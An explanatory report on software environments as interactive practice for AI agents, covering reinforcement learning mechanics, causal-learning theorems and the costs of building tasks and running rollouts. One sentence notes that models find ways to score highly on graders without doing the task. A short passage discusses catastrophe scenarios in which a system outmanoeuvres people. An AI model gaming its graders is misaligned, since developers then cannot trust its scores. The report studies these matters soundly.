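# Software and simulated environments as cheap interactive experience for AI agents

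## What interactive experience is and why text and video may not replace it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as typing commands or clicking buttons, and reading the results. Most current agents run on large language models (LLMs), which get most of their knowledge from passive data: text, images, video and records of other agents' actions, none of which the model influenced. Interactive experience is data that a learner produces by acting and observing the results. AI companies now supply a great deal of it in software, where an agent can attempt the same job thousands of times. Researchers disagree about how far this practice can replace experience of the wider world.

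A faulty program shows the difference between the two kinds of data. Suppose a photo editor keeps crashing, and a learner has two hundred bug reports from its users. Nearly all of them mention large files, so the learner concludes that large files cause the crash. A learner who has the program itself can open a large file without trouble, then open a small file with an accented letter in its name and see the crash. The users' large files all came from one brand of camera, which puts an accent in every file name. The reports were accurate, but no user had tried a file that would separate the two explanations, and someone who only has the reports can't try one either. The second learner can also write a repair, run the program again and find that the repair broke the print function. No archive records this, because nobody had written that repair before. Records of other people's experiments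 can sometimes settle such questions for a passive learner too, and there are formal results on when they can.

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries actions and receives a score, and an algorithm then changes the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe the environment as what the agent acts on and the rules that determine the effects of its actions. They describe a task as an instruction within an environment, paired with a grader, which is a program, model or person that scores the attempt. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In a typical coding task, the environment is a project's source code with some failing tests, the instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests.

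A widely used version of the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several rollouts of the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics, and *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that call software tools. Take eight rollouts of one bug-fixing task. Two pass the tests and score 1; six fail and score 0. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each rollout then gets a weight:

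weight = (score − mean) / standard deviation

For a success this comes to (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and for a failure to (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in the two successful rollouts more likely and those in the six failed ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. The weights sum to zero (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58), so the update depends only on how the rollouts compare within the group. The rarer result gets more weight per rollout. If six rollouts had passed and two had failed, each success would have counted +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

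This is imprecise because every step of a rollout shares the same weight, as *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) sets out. If an agent issues nine sensible commands and then one that ruins the attempt, the algorithm makes all ten less likely. The sensible commands become likely again only over many rollouts, some of which contain the nine without the tenth. This is one reason RL needs so many attempts, and why the cost of each attempt matters so much.

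If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model does not change. For a task that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that *G* rollouts all succeed or all fail is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. When Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small helper model to pick out questions of medium difficulty in advance, the main model reached the same accuracy in up to 78% fewer training steps.

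Professional task builders work around this limit. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. Graders can also reward partial progress. *RLVP* (2026) describes four rollouts of a bug fix that all fail the final test. A bonus for running the tests and a penalty for destructive commands give the rollouts different scores, so the model can still learn something. But someone has to know which intermediate steps deserve a bonus. Without such help, RL can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and in current systems the first lucky successes come from what the model learned from passive data.

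### Four kinds of environment

Environments differ in how realistic they are. The most realistic kind runs real software in a sandbox, which is isolated so that the agent can't harm anything outside it. The sandbox is often a container, a package of files and programs that runs separately from the rest of the machine. The source-code project above is an example.

Engineers also build clones of applications. Barber and Denain mention clones of Airbnb, Excel, Slack and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. On the Airbnb clone, an agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Agents often can't practice on the original, since a thousand copies of an agent can't go around booking real rooms, and Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many clones are too buggy to be useful.

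In a hand-written simulator, engineers have coded the rules of some part of the world. Examples include physics engines such as MuJoCo, in which virtual robots walk and grasp objects. The agent never encounters anything the engineers left out.

A learned simulator, also called a world model, stands in for the real environment by predicting what follows an action, which it has learned to do from data. Nobody has to write the rules, but the predictions can be wrong. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Javed prefers learned simulators, provided the agent builds the model from its own experience. The agent can then correct the model when a prediction fails, whereas an error in a hand-written simulator stays until an engineer notices it.

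The word "simulation" does not fit all four, because code in a sandbox is real. An agent that repairs a program there uses the same compiler and tests as a human programmer, and the repaired file works just as well when someone copies it out. A virtual robot hand, by contrast, does not lift physical objects. In the early 1990s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was urging AI researchers to build mobile robots so that their systems would face the real world. Etzioni (1993) replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that operating systems and databases are also real-world environments, and much cheaper ones. A year later, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal wrote in *Building Softbots for UNIX* that, unlike simulated physical worlds, "software environments are real". They described a software robot that received goals from a user and pursued them by issuing commands to the UNIX operating system.

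That holds more for writing code than for a programmer's job as a whole. A sandbox seldom contains a customer who changes their mind or a colleague who has to maintain the code next year. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that many solutions can pass the same tests even though some are better designed, which the tests do not measure.

### The five conditions of cheap experience

Practice is cheap when five conditions hold:

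- **Speed.** An attempt and its result take seconds or minutes.
- **Many parallel copies.** Thousands of attempts can run at once.
- **Free resets.** After a failure the environment returns to its starting state, with nothing broken and nobody hurt.
- **Automatic grading.** A program or model scores each attempt without waiting for a person.
- **Fidelity to the real setting.** What works in practice also works where it counts.

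The first four conditions resemble lists that AI researchers have drawn up. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that an AI system can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient (it allows many attempts) and rewardable. Wei's list, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, concentrates on the grader, which should be fast, able to check many solutions at once, and closely tied to the true quality of the answer. Wei thinks speed of iteration explains why AI has advanced so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. Neither list includes the environment's fidelity as a separate item. Fidelity needs its own item because noughts and crosses meets the other four conditions perfectly but prepares an agent for almost no other task.

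Bug fixing in a sandbox does well on all five conditions, with the reservation about design quality. Wei's example of a task that does badly is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test for whether it makes a population healthier. It fails on speed and also on free resets, since the participants can't get those years back. A field that fails one or more of the conditions is data-starved. Karpathy expects models to gain skill in fields without a workable reward only by imitation, or by luck in generalising what they learned elsewhere. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much skill carries over from fields with plenty of data to data-starved ones. Another large part is about money, because even in software somebody has to pay to build the tasks and run the attempts.

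### The interaction bottleneck

The interaction bottleneck is the claimed limit on AI capability that remains after passive training, because acting in the world is slow and expensive. Critics of AI catastrophe scenarios rely on this claim, but its best-known premises come from David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect AI to become superhuman. Silver played a central part in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Their April 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argues that experience must overtake human data as the main source of improvement.

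They write that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science is nearly used up, and that human data does not contain the theorems and technologies people have yet to discover. They also argue that a model that only imitates people, without testing its predictions against the world, inherits their errors and becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A system that had learned from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that had learned from those of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People got past each of those views by running experiments and seeing predictions fail.

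Sutton goes further when speaking for himself in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel. Patel suggested that LLMs must contain a model of the world to predict so much text. Sutton answered that they can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. He also doesn't accept next-word prediction as a goal, because the model doesn't influence which words come next. On this view, a passive learner has no standard for judging one action better than another, and so no basis for getting better at achieving things.

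The need for interactive experience is a bottleneck only if that experience cannot be manufactured. Sutton and Javed support this premise with their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton gives two examples of things a synthetic world will not get right: the friction and wear in a robot's motors and the thoughts in another person's mind. In its strongest form, the argument is that skill at achieving goals comes from acting and seeing the consequences, that the consequences that matter occur in a world no program reproduces, and that this world runs at its own pace. The conclusion is that an AI system cannot become generally capable much faster than it can accumulate real experience.

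Silver and Sutton both have a stake in this question. Sutton has founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn as they run (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*), and Silver has a new company valued at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind still think language models can achieve a great deal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

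Even if AI agents need interactive experience, that does not mean the experience must be slow to gather. Silver and Sutton's own leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs produced by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. It went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those interactions were experience in the full sense, and they did not depend on the speed of the physical world. Silver and Sutton also count running code and observing the result as experience. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that a machine that learns from experience could operate entirely on the internet, for instance by learning to route data packets.

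Patel cited the olympiad results as an objection and asked why, if RL can give a language model the goal of solving hard mathematics problems, it can't give it other goals. Sutton replied that mathematics is a matter of computation, like planning, but the consequences of actions in the empirical world have to be learned. Software falls between the two. In principle a program's behaviour follows from its code, but nobody can work it out for a large system with many users. Etzioni and colleagues had already encountered this problem in UNIX. Their softbot had to keep looking because no agent could know every file on every reachable machine, and what it did know soon went out of date. An agent practising in software does learn from consequences, but it doesn't learn about physical problems such as worn motors, and it learns little about other minds.

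One of Sutton's complaints is that language models in use do not learn from surprises as animals do. The parameters of today's models stop changing once training ends. Even very effective practice in software before release would not change this, though it may make surprises less frequent.

Silver and Sutton say that advances which depend on physical experience, such as new drugs, must wait for real-world trials, and that this may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Many catastrophe scenarios assume a system that can outmanoeuvre people soon after training, without years of practice in the physical world. If that practice is a bottleneck and software does not relieve it, such a system would have to acquire its skill slowly, among people who could notice and intervene. If software does relieve it, the system can build up the skill inside a data centre at computer speed.

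## What theory says about learning without acting

Some theorems support Sutton's complaint that language models predict what people would say and not what will happen, and others count against it. The theorems rest on different assumptions about who produced the data, what that person knew, and whether the learner can act later.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose a learner reads the logs of 1,000 jobs that engineers ran on a shared server, half on a fast setting and half on a slow one. Of the fast jobs, 84% finished, against 36% of the slow ones. The logs leave out how busy the server was:

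| Server load | Setting | Jobs | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Fast | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Light | Slow | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Heavy | Fast | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| Heavy | Slow | 450 | 135 (30%) |

The setting makes no difference. The engineers usually chose the fast one when the server was quiet, and a quiet server finishes more jobs. Load is a hidden common cause, or confounder, of both the choice and the result. If the learner now runs every job on the fast setting, 60% will finish, not 84%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation keeps the two numbers apart by writing "do" when someone sets a variable instead of just observing it:

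P(finish | fast) = 420 / 500 = 0.84

P(finish | do(fast)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

On another server, the fast setting might really raise the success rate from 36% to 84%, and the logs would look the same. The learner could not tell the two servers apart from a million more log entries, but it probably could by running a few dozen jobs with the setting chosen by coin toss. If the logs had recorded the load, the learner could have compared the settings under similar load and found the answer without running any jobs.

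The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. As *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises it, observational data alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Some questions may still be answerable, as the server question is once the load is known.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Hidden causes can also mislead a model that learned to predict an expert and then acts in the expert's place. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from the items before it, learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. Every opened box in these records contains the prize.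 When the model chooses for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is ½.

The model has treated its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which would be right if the expert had made that choice. In principle, the remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that it learns from what it finds in the box and not from having opened it.

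Over many steps the mistake reinforces itself. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three (0.75/0.25). But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so they double despite the loss. In two of three sample runs, the model settled on a wrong machine. When the researchers treated its actions as interventions, it found the best machine in all three.

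A chatbot can go wrong in the same way. If it guesses what is on a restaurant's menu, the guess becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next words. People who say what is on a menu usually know, so the chatbot may continue as if its guess were correct.

Training can prevent this if the expert stays available. The model acts, the expert says what they would have done at that point, and the model learns from the answer. Ortega and colleagues explain why recordings can't generally replace the expert. Once the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what happens next. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case where the hidden facts were different. This problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of events, but it is negligible where observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

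Sometimes an expert succeeds only because of information the learner can't see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a stock trader who has a private source of information. A model trained only on the trader's trades predicts a profit whatever trades it makes, but it is as likely to lose money as to make it. Training the model on the results of its own trades would correct this overconfidence, but the model still wouldn't have the trader's information.

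### Compounding errors

An imitator can fail even when nothing is hidden from it. If a steering model drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees views that rarely appear in recordings of good driving, and it may drift further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bounds in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the model departs from the expert on a share ε of steps, measured in situations the expert encounters, and each step costs at most 1, then the imitator's extra cost over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε.

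With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the worst-case loss is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or every step. Suppose the model always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right if it were in the expert's position. Its error rate is 1%, but if the first mistake puts it permanently off course, it loses all 100 steps. If the errors are instead spread evenly, with a 1% chance at each step and no way to recover, the model loses about 37 steps on average.

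Ross and colleagues propose an alternative called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In each round, the model acts, the expert marks the right action for each situation the model got into, and the model trains on all the answers collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

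With *u* = 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps now loses about 1 step instead of 100. With *u* = 20 it loses about 20, and if a mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, which removes DAgger's advantage. The comparison also slightly favors DAgger, because its ε counts errors in the situations the model itself gets into, where 1% may be harder to reach. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on situations it gets itself into, but the model receives a score instead of the expert's answer.

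### When plain imitation is enough

The squared term long looked like the price of learning from recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that an imitator can often avoid it. They train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual action. Language models learn to predict text with the same loss. After *n* recorded runs, the extra cost is at most

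8*R* × log(2*N*/*p*) / *n*

where *R* is the most that a whole run can cost, *N* is the number of different policies (rules for choosing actions) the model could end up with, and *p* is the small probability that the bound fails. The length of the run matters only through *R*. If a run twice as long can cost twice as much, the learner needs twice as many recordings, where the older analysis called for four times as many.

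This is consistent with the older theorem, which starts from an error rate per step. An error rate of 1% per step can mean one mistake in every 100-step run. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If that probability is 1%, 99 runs in 100 match the expert throughout, and the total loss per 100-step run averages at most 1.

The result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a model that can match the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can do better in general. In their experiments, imitators of a virtual walker and of an Atari game player did no worse on long runs than on short ones. Imitators that had to close brackets in the right order did get worse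 as the strings grew longer, because longer strings required a more complex expert.

If the expert's actions vary, the squared dependence on length can return, for interactive learners as well as passive ones. If the model can't match the expert, interaction may help. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that in this case a passive learner could still avoid the growth of errors in principle, but no efficient algorithm can reduce that growth beyond a certain limit.

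Foster and colleagues also constructed a task in which one situation immediately reveals what the expert is doing, but the expert never enters it. A learner who can enter it needs only a few attempts, while one who has only recordings needs many more. They call the example contrived, though the photo editor's bug reports had the same kind of gap. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, proved that interactive correction can beat plain imitation if the expert's effort is measured per answer instead of per complete demonstration.

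The theoretical results are worse for physical movement. A model can match a typed command exactly, but it can only approximate continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the force in a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's error on such actions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes having the model commit to several actions at a time, or including deliberate exploration in the demonstrations. Exponential growth is the worst case, and it did not occur with the virtual walker, whose actions were also continuous. Still, the theory suggests that passive learning is more likely to work well in software than in robotics.

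### Learning from other people's experiments

Passive data can include the results of experiments. If one of the engineers had chosen the server's setting by coin toss and logged the results, anyone reading the log could have learned that the setting makes no difference. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the text used to train language models contains many such records, from scientific articles to descriptions of debugging. So the causal hierarchy theorem's limit on observational data does not apply directly to a model trained on such text.

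Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a passive learner can learn to experiment. Their agent faced five variables, some of which affected others, and the links changed in every episode. It had five steps to set variables and observe the others, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. It trained only by imitating recordings of an expert who first set each variable in turn and then used the results.

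In the training recordings, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the test the strongest influence on E ran through D. The agent discovered this link by experiment and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas an agent that had memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, five of which were marked as relevant, the agent experimented on those five even when it had never seen that combination in training.

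The agent still had to act during the test, and further trials confirmed that watching alone was not enough. It also helped that the recording showed the expert working out the links through experiments. The expert with the two boxes knew the answer in advance, and nothing in that recording showed how. A passive learner can therefore learn more from a debugging diary that lists each test and its result than from a list of a trader's purchases.

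Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had trained only on predicting text. The model had to alter objects and then pick them up to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In the four worked examples in its prompt, the answer was always one of two features, and in the test it was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The researchers caution that their causal systems were small and contained no loops, and they expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

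### What a competent agent must know

Other theorems start from a competent agent and work out what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

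Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, if an agent makes the best decision after any local change to its environment, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the outcome. A local change sets or shifts a variable without reference to the others. They reconstruct the model by presenting the agent with mixtures of changes and finding the mixture at which its decision flips. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

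The proof covers decisions that do not change the environment, such as a diagnosis. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses decisions that change the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that can achieve many goals in a single environment. Suppose the agent must run an unreliable command 100 times and can choose between two goals: at most *k* successes, or more than *k*. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. If its choice switches at around *k* = 70, the command must work about 70% of the time. The agent's choices reveal a prediction of what its actions will do.

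For an agent that achieves goals of up to *n* stages at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.24 for goals of 11 stages and 0.07 for goals of 101. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model of the environment. An agent that only has to get its next step right doesn't need a model.

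The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes a finite environment with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance rather than competence at every goal. Such an agent must know roughly what follows from each action, but it need not know what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent will tell apart situations that its tasks never test. Practice in software, for example, does not require an agent to learn about worn motors.

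None of these results depends on how the agent acquired its knowledge. When Richens and colleagues tested their theorem, the agent learned from records of random actions it had not chosen, in an artificial environment with 20 states. The researchers could still recover an accurate model of the environment from the agent's behaviour. Random actions make good training data because no hidden cause influences them.

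The theorems do support a narrower version of the interaction bottleneck. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Richens and colleagues add that if an agent can't feasibly learn the environment's rules in advance, it must learn some of them while acting, at whatever speed the environment allows.

### Applying the theorems to large models

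None of these theorems neatly fits the training text of a large language model, which mixes observations, reports of experiments, and decisions by people who knew things they did not write down. Whether a model can learn cause and effect from this text therefore depends on the subject. The text probably contains thousands of attempted repairs for a common programming error, along with their results, but it may contain only a negotiator's offers and not the private calculations behind them.

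The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved is also hard to apply, because it requires a model that can match its expert exactly, and the "expert" behind internet text is millions of writers who disagree with one another. The older bound allows a 1% error to ruin a 100-step task, but finding out how often real tasks come near that worst case requires measurement.

A passively trained model can learn how to find out what its actions do, as the agents trained by Lampinen and colleagues did. But no amount of text will answer every question, because more records do not help if all of them share the same hidden cause. In that case, somebody has to run an experiment. The interaction bottleneck therefore depends on how many experiments an agent still needs after it has learned what it can from existing records, and on how long each one takes. In the five-variable task, the agent needed five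 experiments, each a single step in a simulator, but no theorem gives the number needed to design a drug or run a company.

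## What practice in software costs, from interviews, contracts and compute estimates

To give an agent practice in software, a developer pays someone to build the tasks and pays for the computing time the model uses to attempt them. Neither developers nor their suppliers publish price lists, so the available figures come from interviews, industry newsletters and rough calculations, some of them by people who sell tasks.

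### The price of a task

The most detailed prices come from an interview study that Barber and Denain published in early 2026. They interviewed 18 people, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees are anonymous and gave prices they said they had seen or heard of.

Several interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though complex software engineering tasks can occasionally reach $20,000. A founder who sells environments gave this range, and a researcher at a younger lab, a potential buyer, confirmed it, which makes it more believable than a seller's word alone. Only one interviewee gave the figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a newsletter article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, prices a simpler website replica at $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of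 them.

One replica can support hundreds of tasks, and the buyer can reuse it for later models, which lowers the cost of each use. If a replica supports 300 tasks, the Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task and the simple website adds about $67. Two founders said that exclusive rights raise the price four- or fivefold.

### The price of an attempt

Barber and Denain also cite a figure of about $2,400 for the compute a developer spends on each task, which they took from Mechanize, a startup that builds coding environments. Mechanize's founders used to work at Epoch AI, which published the interview study, so the study does not independently confirm the figure.

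*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that a developer spends $2,400 running a model on each task. One attempt at the task, called a rollout, uses 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. At $15 per million tokens, each attempt costs $7.50. The model makes 64 attempts per training or research run, which cost $480, and the developer uses the task in five runs.

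The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model in August 2025. Erdil and colleagues use it because a company that trains on its own computers cannot sell that computing time. They forecast the 500,000 tokens by assuming that rollouts on leading tasks, which then averaged about 100,000 tokens, would become five times as long within a year.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, put a long rollout at $0.10 to $1. In the comments he gave two reasons for his lower estimate: customer prices can easily be three times what the compute costs, and companies also train on many smaller tasks. He accepted that the gap narrows for the hardest software tasks, and another commenter noted that those often use millions of tokens. The total depends heavily on these assumptions:

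| Assumption | One rollout | 320 rollouts (64 × 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues' forecast length | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Forecast length, with a threefold markup removed | $2.50 | $800 |
| Rollout length in August 2025 | $1.50 | $480 |
| Greenblatt, high | $1.00 | $320 |
| Greenblatt, low | $0.10 | $32 |

Even at the highest estimated cost per attempt, a $2,000 task costs as much as 267 attempts at it, and at $1 per attempt it costs as much as 2,000.

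### How much practice developers run

Leading labs tend to keep the details of their RL training confidential, but NVIDIA has disclosed that it used about 1.2 million rollouts, with 37 datasets and 21 graders, to train Nemotron 3 Super, one of its open models. At the prices in the table, those rollouts would have cost between $120,000 and $9 million.

Kourabi and Patel report that labs such as the developer of the Chinese model Kimi can run more than 10,000 environments at once. If each rollout took an hour, 10,000 environments would finish 1.2 million rollouts in five days, while a single agent working without a break would need 137 years.

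Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), think RL will eventually need far more practice than it uses now. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* measures practice by the time a person would take to do each task once. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about six years of work day and night. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If a developer used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, RL would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. That is a thousand times as many, and so corresponds to about 6,000 years of tasks. They round this to 10,000 years and compare it with all the labour that went into the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

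The estimate assumes that developers will keep making as many attempts per task as DeepSeek did. With ten times as many attempts per task, the same compute would use up a tenth as many tasks. Barnett and colleagues say there is little data on whether the number of attempts will rise or fall, and they trust only the estimate's order of magnitude.

Whether anyone could afford this much practice depends on how long the tasks are. Six thousand years is about 50 million hours, enough for 600 million five-minute problems but only about 6 million eight-hour jobs. If the eight-hour jobs sold for $200 to $2,000 each, the set would cost roughly $1.3 billion to $13 billion. Longer tasks probably cost more to build, so the true figure could be higher. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on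 compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

Barnett and colleagues propose making so many tasks through "replication training", in which the agent receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program provides the right answers, but engineers still have to write thorough tests. They doubt that this training would be enough to automate all work. They suspect that an AI trained this way could complete complex software projects but might not be competent at management or at planning outside software.

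### What more RL compute buys

More practice also brings diminishing returns. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an Oxford AIGI essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives a reason. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token by comparing its prediction with the real one. In RL, it may generate thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback, and a pass-or-fail result then provides at most one bit of information.

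In October 2025 Ord estimated how RL training compute compares with longer reasoning, using charts that OpenAI had released for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Letting a model write 100 times as much before answering raised its score from about 20% to 80%. OpenAI would have had to multiply the RL training compute by about 10,000 to get the same gain. As a rule of thumb, ten times the RL compute raises scores about as much as letting the model write three times as much before answering.

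By that rule, the thousandfold increase that Barnett and colleagues considered would help the model about as much as letting it think 32 times as long (√1,000 ≈ 32). That is a large gain, about three quarters of the way from 20% to 80%. The developer also pays for the training only once, while longer thinking costs extra every time someone uses the model.

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute as long as RL was a small part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025, and Ord thought that other leading labs were not far behind. He concluded that RL would soon stop providing gains for little extra compute.

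Evidence from 2026 suggests that some developers had more room than that to increase RL compute. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training, including RL, as for its pretraining, and that the figure for Alibaba's Qwen models was around 5%. A developer at 5% can multiply its RL compute by 20 before it equals pretraining compute, which by Ord's rule is worth about 4.5 times as much thinking. Kourabi and Patel also credit RL and other post-training for 18 months of progress at OpenAI, because o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model. This is compatible with Ord's view that RL helped mainly by teaching models to use longer thinking.

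Ord also expected that the cost of using a model would have to grow exponentially for progress to stay on trend. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, which Anthropic attributes to a lower price and better efficiency. The drop is evidence against a simple version of Ord's forecast, but it does not test the ratio between RL and thinking time, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

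### Why good tasks are scarce

Developers can buy millions of attempts, but good tasks are harder to get. Kourabi and Patel describe how *SWE-rebench*, a collection of coding tasks, was built from public code. The process starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 software projects on GitHub and keeps only those that solved a described problem and came with tests. A program then runs the tests in a container to confirm that at least one fails before the change and that all the failing ones pass after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty proposed changes. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

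Automation can increase the supply of practice tasks. In the *SWE-smith* project, a language model adds bugs to working code, and a program keeps the ones that make a test fail. But this only works where tests already exist. For office work, someone usually has to design the task and decide what counts as a good result.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, and that the hard part was managing them and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model to do it. Graders also need many rounds of repair, because models find ways to score highly without doing the task. One founder said the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could make tasks of the required quality.

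Developers spend much more on compute than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), the venture capital firm Wing VC estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year and expects this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would still be under $500 million. Both figures may be right, because Wing VC counts only coding and computer-use suppliers, and Anthropic may not have spent the amount it discussed. Both are far below the $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in six months.

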